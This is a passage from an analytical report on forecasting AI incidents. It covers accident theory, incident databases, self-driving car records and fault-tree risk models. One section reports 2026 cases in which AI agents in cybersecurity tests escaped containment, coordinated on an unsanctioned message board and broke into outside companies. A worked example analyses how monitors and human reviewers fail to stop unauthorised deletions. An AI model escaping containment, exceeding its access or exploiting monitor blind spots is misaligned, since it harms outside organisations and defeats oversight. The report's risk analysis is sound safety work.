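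Extra safety measures can also add to the risk. Maas argues that monitors and automatic fail-safes are further parts that can fail silently, and that they encourage people to trust the system too much. His example is the Patriot air defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Gulf War after operators approved incorrect requests out of habit. Whether a given monitor prevents more incidents than it causes depends on the monitor, so Perrow's theory alone can't settle it.

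### Organisations that rarely fail

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and their collaborators approached the problem from the other side. They studied organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, including nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and electricity grids, and called them high-reliability organisations. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, lists five of their habits:

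- They study every known failure and near miss, and treat a quiet period as a reason to look harder.
- They employ people with varied training, so that someone will question the obvious explanation of an odd event.
- A small group always keeps track of what the system is doing.
- Teams practise improvising responses to surprises.
- Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations.

If these habits work, they get around Perrow's dilemma, because staff make decisions locally while training and a shared culture give them the same goals. Incidents would then be likely when an organisation without these habits runs a dangerous technology.

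Dietterich applies this to face recognition. In 15 deployments at public events, South Wales Police caught 234 people with outstanding warrants but had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alarms were wrong. He can imagine a police force coping with that if staff carefully check every alarm, but not how an officer wearing a body camera could do so while facing someone believed to be armed. The same software with the same error rate could therefore cause few incidents in one setting and many in the other, so testing the software alone isn't enough to forecast them.

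Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that the researchers studied the right systems. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers decoupled it. Controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time for correcting mistakes. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier can postpone its flights in bad weather. La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini themselves described staff who knew almost everything technical about their work, which would hardly be possible in a system with complex interactions in Perrow's sense. On this reading, the safe organisations support Perrow's theory because they are not the kind of system he considered dangerous.

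Dulac and colleagues also dispute Roberts's test for high reliability, under which an organisation qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. They object that nearly any surviving organisation would pass, since one can imagine a failure at every second of the day. They would instead compare accident rates over a common period of activity, and they note that aircraft carrier landings do rather badly by that standard. Likewise, an AI company that reports millions of harmless conversations has shown little until someone compares its incident rate with another company's.

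Williams and Yampolskiy describe a proposal that reconciles Perrow's theory with high-reliability theory by taking time into account. A well-run organisation can stay safe for years while its daily practice slowly departs from its written procedures. When an emergency then forces everyone to coordinate closely, the staff aren't ready, and the accident looks like the kind Perrow describes. This is plausible, and it gives forecasters a reason not to rely on an old safety record. But a defender of high-reliability theory can always reply that an organisation that has an accident had already stopped being reliable, so the proposal would be useful in a forecast only if someone measured the drift before the accident.

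### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because he treated redundancy as the only engineering remedy. Redundancy does add complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also replace a dangerous material, separate parts that don't need to interact, or limit the damage, as lifeboats do even when nobody foresaw how the ship would sink. On this view, system accidents would be inevitable only until people change the design.

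Nancy Leveson's alternative, systems safety, starts from the fact that an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification. Safety is therefore a property of the whole system, including managers and incentives. Engineers look for hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm, and either design them out or add controls that return the system to a normal state.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI. One of its cases is a model that selected patients for extra medical care, using past healthcare costs to measure how ill they were. Less is spent on Black patients in the US for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers missed this even though they had worried about bias. Testing how well the model predicted costs would not have revealed the problem, because the hazard came from using costs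 to decide who needed care.

Kroll and colleagues argue that people knew about the hazards behind the famous disasters beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. They reject the idea that these disasters were freak interactions nobody could have foreseen. If they are right about the usual pattern, a list of known and unrepaired hazards should predict incidents better than a measure of complexity. If Perrow's pattern of unforeseen interactions is more common, such a list will miss the worst accidents, because nobody will have written down the hazards that cause them. AI safety staff could test this by recording known hazards now and checking later how many incidents involved hazards on the list.

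### Can anyone measure complexity and coupling?

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected that Perrow defined complexity and coupling too loosely for anyone to test the theory. Williams and Yampolskiy ran into this difficulty when they applied it to AI. They ask users to rate both variables from 1 to 5, but concede that classifying coupling can be "nebulous" and that complexity is "ultimately subjective", since a process that baffles a beginner may look simple to an expert. Dulac and colleagues add that, as Perrow defines the terms, tight coupling itself leads to complex interactions, which would mean that the two axes of his chart aren't independent.

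Loose definitions let people classify a system after they know how it turned out. Before 2000, many feared that date errors in old software would set off a chain of failures around the world. The failures that did occur stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought, though he also credited the repairs made beforehand. He may well be right, but if we infer loose coupling from the quiet outcome, we can't then use it to explain that outcome. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* makes the related point that no accident-free record can rule out a future normal accident. Forecasters can avoid classifying systems in hindsight by having someone rate them before the outcomes are known, and preferably by having several people do it separately to see whether they agree.

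A few researchers have tried to measure the variables. Wolf's *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) noted that the theory had been tested very few times since 1984 and offered a statistical test. In *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), Wolf studied 70 US petroleum refineries from 1993 to 1997. He treated a refinery's resources as a factor associated with coupling, presumably because spare resources provide slack, and found a statistically significant relationship between resources and reliability (p = 0.01). If there were no real connection, a relationship at least that strong would appear in about one in a hundred such studies.

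This is better evidence than a collection of disasters, because the sample wasn't limited to refineries that had blown up. But it is also consistent with explanations other than Perrow's. A refinery short of money probably also postpones maintenance and hires less experienced staff, so ordinary component failures would produce the same relationship. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect. Perrow also notes that the industry's accident statistics left out deaths among contractors, who often did the most dangerous work.

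No comparable measurement exists in the AI papers discussed here. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggested that someone might one day quantify such theories for situations where people delegate tasks to AI systems. Williams and Yampolskiy's scores are a start, but their first example shows how far off a rating can be. They estimated that a robot vacuum cleaner could do at most a few hundred dollars' worth of damage. Before they published, a similar robot got tangled in the hair of someone asleep on the floor, and paramedics had to free the person. They acknowledged in a footnote that this was more harm than they had thought possible.

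### The 2026 break-ins

In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered the systems of outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Barkett and colleagues, citing OpenAI's report, say agents escaped containment by combining several weaknesses and compromised another company's working systems.

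All four companies had given models a task that involved attacking computers, and in each case the barrier between the test and the outside world was weaker than the testers believed. The UK AI Security Institute's test also involved attacking computers, but its testers had opened the connection to the outside world on purpose. Combining such a task with an unexpectedly weak barrier can easily lead to an incident, because a model that is trying to break into something will try whatever it can reach, including systems its testers didn't intend it to reach.

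The OpenAI case also fits Perrow well because tests that the designers thought were separate formed a single system of interacting parts. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues had classed AI as loosely coupled because few people connected models to one another, but they predicted that this would change. They were right that connections would increase, although they were thinking of ones that engineers would build deliberately.

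Speed seems to have mattered less than the theory suggests. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers. An attack lasting three days leaves plenty of time to shut down a test if someone can see what is happening. In Williams and Yampolskiy's terms, the weak points were observability and human attention more than time delay.

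Perrow's idea of a normal accident also seems a doubtful fit for most of these incidents. Misconfiguring a test is a preventable mistake, much like the errors that led him to exclude Bhopal. Systems safety arguably fits better, since a model that attacks computers during a hacking test is doing roughly what the testers asked, and the hazard was an open route to somebody else's machines. The evidence for race pressure is weaker still. Barkett and colleagues argue that competition makes AI companies careless, and hurried staff may well configure tests badly. Showing that this happened here would require comparing the barriers around tests set up under tight deadlines with those around tests set up without them.

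### The tests in which nothing happened

Perrow himself describes a basic weakness in lists of conditions drawn from accidents. If investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B, and no one looks at the plants that had both but no accident. An unrecognised condition C may have made the difference. Barkett and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their three historical cases show how the dynamics operate, "not how often they end in failure".

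Some arithmetic shows how misleading the failures can be on their own. Suppose two companies each run 1,000 cybersecurity tests and have 20 break-ins, and in both companies 18 of the 20 involved agents that could exchange messages. Anyone who read only the 20 incident reports would blame the messages in both cases. The picture changes once the other 980 tests come in:

| | Company A | Company B |
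|---|---|---|
| Tests in which agents could exchange messages | 900 | 300 |
| Break-in rate with messages | 18 of 900 (2%) | 18 of 300 (6%) |
| Break-in rate without messages | 2 of 100 (2%) | 2 of 700 (0.3%) |

At company A, tests with messages were no more likely to end in a break-in than tests without them. Messages appeared in 90% of the break-ins because they appeared in 90% of the tests. At company B, tests with messages were 21 times as likely to end in a break-in as tests without them.

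This is a practical problem because many of the listed conditions are widespread. Kroll and colleagues write that the preconditions of disaster, such as constant rush, weak controls and a reluctance to hear bad news, exist throughout the information technology sector. If nearly every company has them, investigators will find them after nearly every incident, whether or not they make incidents more likely.

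Hindsight makes it harder to tell which conditions make incidents likely. Perrow recounts that US inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it had a gas leak, then described it afterwards as an accident waiting to happen. Accidents are also open to interpretation. Perrow attributes Three Mile Island to unforeseen interactions, while Barkett and colleagues attribute it to years of informal workarounds that had become standard practice. Both explanations fit the accident, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

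Necessary conditions are a partial exception. An agent can't break into an outside organisation without some route to it, so it's clear even without comparison cases that a complete barrier would prevent such break-ins. But a forecast also requires knowing how often an open route leads to a break-in, which can't be determined from the failures alone.

A company can compare its incidents with a random sample of its uneventful tests, as epidemiologists often compare patients who have a rare disease with a sample of healthy people. If company B drew 100 of its uneventful tests at random, messages would have been possible in about 29 of them. The odds that messages were possible are 18 to 2 among the break-ins and 29 to 71 among the uneventful tests. This gives an odds ratio of 22, close to the true rate ratio of 21. The two ratios agree only when incidents are rare. The incident rate itself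 can't be calculated from the sample alone, so the company must also state how many tests it ran.

The uneventful tests should resemble the failed ones in other respects, particularly the model, task and run length. The AI Security Institute's report covers its uneventful runs too, but all the runs had live internet access, so it can't show how much that access raised the incident rate. A randomised experiment could measure this, and using a simulated outside world would prevent harm as long as the simulation stays isolated from the real one.

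## How well have forecasts of AI incident counts done, and what do counts measure?

Few companies publish the records needed to compare failed runs with uneventful ones. Forecasters of AI incidents in general have instead extended the trend in counts from two public collections of news reports. Only a few such forecasts exist, and most look ahead to 2030. The clearest result so far is for 2025, when the forecast was 10–17% too low even though forecasters made it when the year was nearly over.

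### Two collections of news reports

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. The report describes these human-reviewed records as high in quality but slow to appear, and skewed towards English-language media and highly visible events.

The OECD's monitor is automated and much larger. It draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. According to the OECD, language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. Stanford HAI reports 435 incidents for January 2026.

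Stanford HAI notes that both collections show a sharp increase. Because both depend on journalists, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources would be. If newspapers covered AI less, both counts would probably fall.

The database's count also depends on where a few editors look. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 109 new entries from February to April 2026. Atherton had been searching Balkan and other southeastern European news sources for incidents the database had missed, such as Bulgarian advertisements from 2024 that apparently used deepfakes of well-known locals to sell medical products. Nine of the first 25 entries concern events from 2024 or 2025, so the total for 2024 was still rising in 2026.

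The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gathers articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. A lawsuit that returns to the news can therefore be counted twice. The definition of a hazard is also loose in practice. Six of the 17 entries on the monitor's front page for one day in late 2026 were hazards, including a credit-rating agency's stress test and a plan to put a data centre in orbit. Two others appear to cover the same breach of Canadian government networks. Because the combined count includes hazards, forecasting it partly means forecasting how often banks and regulators issue warnings.

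### A forecast for 2025 and 2030

In November 2025, a team at a forecasting hackathon used the AI Incident Database to forecast yearly totals up to 2030. Their main tool was Poisson regression, which treats each year's count as a draw from a Poisson distribution and lets the expected count grow by a constant factor each year. Because the count had risen faster since about 2021, the team let the growth factor change in that year. In simplified form, the model is

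log(expected incidents in year t) = a + bt + c × max(0, t − 2021)

Before 2021, the expected count grows by a factor of e^b each year, and afterwards by e^(b + c). The full model also gives recent years more weight, and a final step prevents the forecast from falling, so the model estimates only how fast the count will rise. The median forecasts were 302 incidents for 2025 and 1,902 for 2030, or growth of about 44% a year.

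For each year from 2022 to 2024, the team tested the model by fitting it only to earlier years and forecasting that year's total. The model forecast 91, 120 and 204 incidents, and the actual counts were 98, 149 and 215. Its mean error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for a baseline that scaled up the average of the previous three years by recent growth.

The model's advantage comes entirely from 2024, and the baseline was closer in both 2022 and 2023. The baseline was also easy to beat in 2024. Assuming that the growth of 2023 would repeat gives a forecast of about 227, an error of 12, compared with 11 for the model. The model also had some help from hindsight. The version used to "forecast" 2022 already included a shift to faster growth in 2021, but nobody could have known at the end of 2021 that the faster growth would last.

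The team also set the width of the 90% intervals in hindsight, adjusting it until the intervals contained the counts for all three test years. It then cited those same years as evidence that the intervals were well calibrated. Even without this adjustment, three years would be weak evidence, because intervals that contain the true count only half the time would still contain it in all three years one time in eight.

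The team's headline claim was that recorded incidents could rise 6 to 11 times by 2030. They got those multiples by dividing both ends of their 90% interval for 2030, about 1,250 to 2,500, by 215. They call 215 the 2025 figure, but it's their count for 2024. Their median for 2025 is 302, which would make the increase about four to eight times.

The forecast can first be tested against 2025, for which Stanford HAI counts 362 incidents. That is 60 more than the median forecast, which was 17% too low. But the two sources don't cover quite the same incidents, since Stanford HAI has 233 for 2024 and the team had 215. If the team's data would have missed the same share in 2025, the comparable total is about 334, and the forecast was about 10% too low.

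The team made this forecast after ten months of 2025, when the database had already recorded more incidents than in all of 2024. They scaled up the count so far by the share of a year's total that had usually arrived by that month. Because they were mostly estimating the last part of the year and reports that editors had yet to add, the result is less impressive than it would be for a forecast made a year ahead.

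The median forecast for 2026 is 438. Atherton lists 109 entries for three months, equivalent to 436 a year, but the close match is probably a coincidence. More than a third of the first 25 entries are for events from earlier years, and editors will keep finding events from 2026 long after the year ends. The AI Security Institute's July test is entry 1633, which is 163 higher than the last entry for April, so the database has kept growing at a broadly similar pace. That growth still doesn't give a total for events that happened in 2026.

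The forecast of 1,902 entries in 2030 also assumes that the editors can add more than five a day. They added about 1.2 a day in early 2026. If nobody pays for more editors, the count could level off while incidents continue to increase.

The team also split its totals among seven risk domains. For 2030, the median forecasts were highest for malicious use (691 incidents) and misinformation (419). These domains come from an MIT scheme, and MIT uses language models to label the database's incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. MIT plans to relabel the whole database with updated models and instructions, so the labels used to check the domain forecasts in 2030 may differ from those used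 to make them.

### Forecasts of the OECD's counts

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) uses the OECD monitor's combined monthly counts of incidents and hazards from January 2018 to October 2024. The counts rose from about 20 a month in 2018 to more than 500 by late 2023, and peaked at 844 in early 2024. The paper forecasts later counts with exponential smoothing, which bases forecasts on a weighted average of past values and gives older values less weight.

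Cebrian and colleagues describe three scenarios for 2030. If adoption of AI goes unchecked, the count passes 2,500 a month. If regulation slows the growth, the count reaches about 1,000. Under strong oversight, it starts to fall after 2025 and may end up below its level at the time of the forecast. They don't attach probabilities to the scenarios, and past counts alone can't show how much regulation would slow growth. Because the scenarios range from a steep rise to a fall, one of them will probably resemble what happens.

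Stanford HAI's chart of the OECD monitor covers only incidents, while Cebrian and colleagues also included hazards. The chart, which runs from 2020 to early 2026, peaks at 435 incidents in January 2026. That is about half of Cebrian and colleagues' peak of 844, but because the two series cover different things, the gap doesn't show that the decline came early.

The OECD also changed its method in November 2024, the month after their data end. It replaced the older machine-learning techniques it had used to identify incidents and hazards with two OpenAI language models. The smaller model discards events that seem unrelated, and the larger one checks the rest. The OECD also began relabelling its older records with the new method. No month of 2024 exceeds 435 in Stanford HAI's chart, so at least 409 of the 844 records in the peak month have either changed category or been left out as hazards.

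A count that includes hazards makes a fairer comparison. The OECD's front page listed about 18,935 records in late 2026 and about 19,533 three weeks later, an increase of roughly 28 a day, or 850 a month. That rate is level with the old peak and not far below the middle scenario for 2030. (The OECD's description of its method gives the daily average as about 30 in one place and about 10 in another.) But nobody knows how many records the old method would have found in the same news. A better test would be to fit the same smoothing to the relabelled series up to October 2024 and compare the projections with the later counts.

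A shorter forecast gives the method less time to change. Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), a question on a public forecasting site, asked how many the OECD would record for healthcare, drugs and biotechnology from February to May 2026. The total for those months had been 59 in 2024 and 103 in 2025. On the day the question opened, the forecasts were:

| Incidents and hazards, February–May 2026 | Probability |
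|---|---|
| Fewer than 75 | 0% |
| 75–104 | 7% |
| 105–134 | 72.5% |
| 135–164 | 18.5% |
| 165 or more | 2% |

Simple rules give very different answers. Repeating the previous year's count gives 103, in a range the forecasters thought unlikely. Repeating the previous year's growth gives 180, which they thought even less likely. Holding the count at May 2025's level of 32 a month gives 128, in the range they favoured. The forecasts were very early, since every answer had started at 20% that day. The site settles the question from the OECD's chart, so anyone can check the outcome by adding up the four monthly totals.

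Even for this question, the change of method could explain some of the growth that forecasters saw on the question page. The new classifier produced the figure of 103 for 2025, but the figure of 59 for 2024 may come from records that the OECD had not yet relabelled.

### What a count contains

Even if all these forecasts had been exactly right, they would have predicted only the number of recorded incidents, which depends on exposure and reporting as well as on the incident rate. The table below gives two hypothetical explanations for a count that doubles from 50 to 100.

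| | Year 1 | Year 2, if the chatbot became safer | Year 2, if it became more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 200 million | 100 million |
| Incidents per million conversations | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Share of incidents recorded | 10% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Recorded incidents | 50 | 100 | 100 |

The bottom row alone doesn't show whether the rate fell by a fifth or doubled. Real counts have the same limitation. The AI Incident Database's total rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. Assuming reporting stayed the same, incidents per use fell by 22% if AI use doubled over that period, but rose by 29% if use grew by only 20%.

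Mengesha and colleagues point out that a stable bias affects trends in incident counts less than it affects levels. If editors record 10% of incidents every year, the 10% cancels out when a forecaster divides one year's count by another's. But reporting has changed a good deal. Editors have searched new countries, the OECD has replaced its classifier, and public attention has grown.

Incident counts can also attract attention that raises later counts. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, report that a post on the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran a headline about deepfake fraud "on an industrial scale" and credited a "study". Readers of such a headline may well report more cases, and editors may look for more.

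The OECD has tried to adjust for media attention by dividing incidents by all AI-related news events. In January 2026, the developers of its monitor reported that the number of incidents was growing but that their share of these events had stayed stable. According to the monitor's front page, the share has gone down. This is good evidence that harm isn't taking up a growing part of AI news, but the share isn't an incident rate, because the number of news events doesn't measure how much people use AI. Even with a stable share, harm per use could be falling if use has grown faster than news coverage, or rising if journalists have lost interest in familiar kinds of harm.

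The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's records into 14 themes, such as cyberattacks and child safety, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. A theme's share can fall even as its cases increase, if cases of other kinds increase faster.

Surveys offer a check that doesn't depend on journalists. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. So incidents may be becoming more frequent in a small group of organisations while most still notice none. That differs from a 55% rise across all organisations, though an organisation can only report the incidents it knows about.

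### A check against California's records

Self-driving cars are a rare case where outsiders can compare news-based incident counts with better data. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days and autonomous miles every year, or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which cover July 2014 to February 2025 and are based on 565 news reports.

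The news reports appeared 170 days after the incident on average, but a few very late reports pull this average up. Abraham and colleagues fitted a delay curve that implies a median of about 17 days, with about 12% of reports taking more than a year. For deepfake incidents since 2021, the median delay was one day.

Epidemiologists correct for such delays by "nowcasting", or estimating how many recent cases have yet to appear in the data. Under the fitted curve, about 82% of reports arrive within six months. If nine incidents from a given month have been reported after six months, the estimated total is 9/0.82, or about 11. This method works only if future delays resemble past ones. For example, an editor who starts searching old Croatian newspapers will add incidents that a curve fitted to earlier delays would not have predicted.

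Abraham and colleagues then sorted each month into one of six phases, ranging from no known incidents through rapid expansion to rare and under control. The phase depended on how high the count was and whether it was rising. They did this separately for the database and for California's reports, over 85 months that both cover. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a fraction of the most it could exceed it by:

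kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the database was almost useless for working out the phase in California's records. Simple reporting delays don't explain the poor agreement, because shifting one series of monthly counts by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation from 0.12 to no more than 0.20.

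Some of the disagreement was unavoidable because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in a phase that never occurs in California's series. In the other 39 months, the phases matched about 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. The sources also record different things. The database's 75 incidents include some from outside California and some that involved Teslas under human supervision, while the state collects reports of collisions too minor for newspapers to cover. The low kappa means that nobody could have used the number of incidents in the database to follow collisions on California's roads, but it doesn't mean that the database's records are wrong.

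The most striking mismatch followed the robotaxi company Cruise's suspension of operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions fell to nearly zero in the state's records, but the database's news-based count rose slightly over the following six months because press coverage had surged. A forecaster who relied on that count could have concluded that the suspension had increased incidents.

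California's mileage data also allow a rough estimate of the incident rate. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database has 39 incidents and the companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in the state, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly count was flat, while the rate per mile drifted down. Abraham and colleagues take this to suggest that the incidents are due to more driving rather than more dangerous driving. They may be right, but the fall in the rate could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), and some of the incidents happened outside California, while the mileage covers only driving in the state.

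The evidence on the raw count is no stronger. In the same paper, a straight-line fit to the full period since 2014 shows no significant trend, while a regression designed for counts shows a significant rise of 44% every 37 months. The paper's forecast for the following year was 0.8 incidents a month, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 2.5. A month can't have a negative number of incidents, so the method clearly works poorly for counts this small.

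Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should read the incident reports instead of letting a statistical model classify the counts. When they tried this with California incidents, excluding Teslas, they identified three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, an early Cruise collision in 2022 and Cruise's exit in 2023. They report that two of these match important boundaries in the state's data. But they already knew what had happened, and a fair test would use experts who hadn't seen the state's records. They also acknowledge that the turning points reflect how many cars were on the road, not how dangerous each car was.

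### Deepfakes, where nobody counts the uses

Deepfakes have no equivalent of California's mileage reports, because anonymous people make them with software that anyone can copy. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and had to approximate exposure from the number of stars (public bookmarks) that eight popular deepfake tools had received on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving each star's weight every two years. They also adjusted for public attention, using Google searches for the word "deepfake". They used the incidents left over after these adjustments as their measure of risk.

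The raw count stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. The adjusted measure shifted earlier, in March 2022, and stayed above its long-run average for all 43 remaining months. This result held under different values for the rate at which stars lose weight and for several settings of the statistical model.

It is less certain that the shift reflects a change in danger per use. GitHub stars measure programmers' interest in a tool, not how many fakes people made with it. If most users moved to commercial apps with no GitHub page, their activity would look like extra risk rather than extra exposure. The adjustment for attention is also uncertain, since the estimated effect of Google searches was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Varying the settings can't reveal either problem, because every version relies on the same stars and searches.

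Naming the final phase also required judgement. The standard rules label the months since March 2022 "endemic and mitigated", meaning that incidents persist but safeguards contain them. Abraham and colleagues chose "endemic and unmitigated" instead, because nobody had shown that any outside intervention reduced the risk at a structural level. Their description may well be better, but a government might respond quite differently to each label.

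When no good measure of exposure exists, Mengesha and colleagues recommend combining several partial ones, and giving no estimate if the highest plausible value is still more than 100 times the lowest. For voice-clone fraud, an analyst could multiply census figures by the share of survey respondents who say scammers have contacted them.

### What mandatory reporting can repair

California's rules for self-driving cars improve the count. Companies are likely to report a collision because they face penalties for hiding one. Reporting delays are short, and press interest doesn't affect what companies must report. The mileage reports supply the exposure, measured in miles driven.

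Most AI reporting laws offer much less. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports under the EU AI Act go to different authorities, and that no one is required to combine or publish them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only a few developers. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required reports of AI incidents specifically. Legislators could fix many of these gaps by requiring companies to report the number of conversations or agent runs along with the incidents, and requiring that both be published.

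Some gaps would remain even then. A company can report only what it notices, and a chatbot's developer may never learn what a user did after closing the app. If a fraudster clones a voice with software written by volunteers, the volunteers often can't know about the fraud, and the fraudster won't report it. Companies also have to judge whether an event meets the legal definition, and they have reasons to decide that it doesn't.

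A new reporting duty would also make past counts a poor guide to future ones. If it raised the share of incidents on record from 10% to 60%, the count would grow sixfold with no change in how often AI systems cause harm. Sixfold growth is the low end of the hackathon team's headline range for 2030, so their forecast could come true through better reporting alone. Regulators could limit this problem by running the old and new reporting systems side by side for a year or two, so forecasters could measure how much of the increase comes from better reporting.

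## How do risk models and expert judgement turn conditions into probabilities?

Even perfect reporting can't give a reliable rate for an event that has never happened. Engineers in aerospace and nuclear power faced this problem decades ago. They split a rare accident into steps that happen more often, estimate the probability of each step and combine the estimates. When a step has no data, they ask experts to estimate its probability.

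### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards to its causes. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) traces the technique to Bell Laboratories in 1962. The accident is the "top event", and logical gates connect it to basic events such as a broken part. An event above an AND gate happens only if everything below it happens, while an event above an OR gate happens if at least one thing below it does.

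Suppose a company carries out 100,000 agent runs a year and wants to know how likely an agent is to delete customer records permanently without authorisation. A monitor blocks suspicious actions automatically. A person on duty also watches an activity log and can undo a deletion within an hour. All the numbers here are invented:

| Basic event | Probability |
|---|---|
| An engineer copies an administrator's settings, so the agent can delete records | 1% of runs |
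| A connected app gives the agent the same permission | 1% of runs |
| An agent with that permission tries to delete records | 1% |
| The monitor fails to block the attempt | 5% |
| The person on duty responds too late | 10% |

Either of the first two events gives the agent excessive permissions, so an OR gate joins them. Its probability is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 2%. An AND gate joins the rest, which gives

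0.02 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.000001

That is one permanent deletion in a million runs, or about a 10% chance of at least one in a year.

Analysts also look for minimal cut sets, which *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) defines as sets of basic events that must happen together for the system to fail. This tree has two, one for each way of getting the permission. Both include failures by the monitor and the person on duty, so improving either barrier helps however the agent got the permission.

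An event tree works forwards from an initial event, here an agent's attempt to delete records. The company should see about 20 attempts a year. The monitor blocks 19 of them, and the person on duty undoes 90% of the rest. A permanent deletion would therefore happen once every ten years on average, but the company could check within a year or two whether there are about 20 attempts a year and whether the monitor misses about one of them.

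### When two barriers share a cause

The multiplication assumes that the monitor and the person fail independently. Now suppose that both rely on the same logging system, which is down 1% of the time. During an outage the monitor sees nothing and the person's log stays empty. Each barrier's overall failure rate is still 5% or 10%, so outside outages the monitor fails about 4.04% of the time and the person about 9.09%. The chance that both fail is then

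0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404 × 0.0909 ≈ 0.0136

If the barriers fail independently, the probability that they all fail is 0.005, and the chance of at least one permanent deletion in a year is about 10%. If the person is more likely to be late when the monitor fails, deletions become 2.7 times as likely and the yearly chance rises to 24%. In the worst case, the person is late every time the monitor fails. Deletions are then ten times as likely as with independent barriers, and the yearly chance is 63%.

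Shared causes matter even more when the barriers are good. If each barrier fails once in 1,000 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million attempts. If a shared outage disables both once in 10,000 attempts, that estimate is about 100 times too low. The company can't discover the problem by testing each barrier separately, because each barrier's failure rate is the same whether or not the failures are independent.

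A shared cause can also be human. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists unclear escalation paths and automation bias (people's tendency to trust an automated system too much) among the conditions that affect whether anyone catches a failure. If a monitor nearly always works, the person on duty may stop reading the log, and will then be late to catch the failures that the monitor misses.

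The inputs can be badly wrong too. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those monitors looked for different problems, but if the monitor in the example missed 38.3% of attempts instead of 5%, deletions would be nearly eight times as likely.

A fault tree includes only the failures someone thought of, so every other failure gets a probability of zero. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that fault trees can fall short because AI systems fail in new ways and because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applied three methods from systems safety to a coding agent inside an AI company and identified hazardous scenarios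 that current frameworks leave out. In the UK AI Security Institute's July test, agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had set up for them, a possibility few people would have included in a fault tree beforehand.

### Three attempts to model AI risk

A Bayesian network can represent shared causes directly. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and the arrows show which quantities affect which. In the example, arrows would run from the logging outage to both barriers. The network gives the same answer as the calculation above, but analysts can also use it to revise the probabilities when they get new evidence. If the monitor has just missed a deletion, there is a 20% chance that the logging system is down (0.01/0.05), so the chance that the person will be late rises from 10% to 27%.

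SaferAI, a research organisation, has built such networks for cyberattacks. It began with a pilot, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), on a single step in which a criminal group tries to develop malware and install it at a large company. The input was the hardest task a language model could solve on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and the output was the group's chance of success with that model's help. The experts were told to assume a 25% chance of success without a model. They estimated 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and 40–65% with a model that could solve Cybench's hardest tasks.

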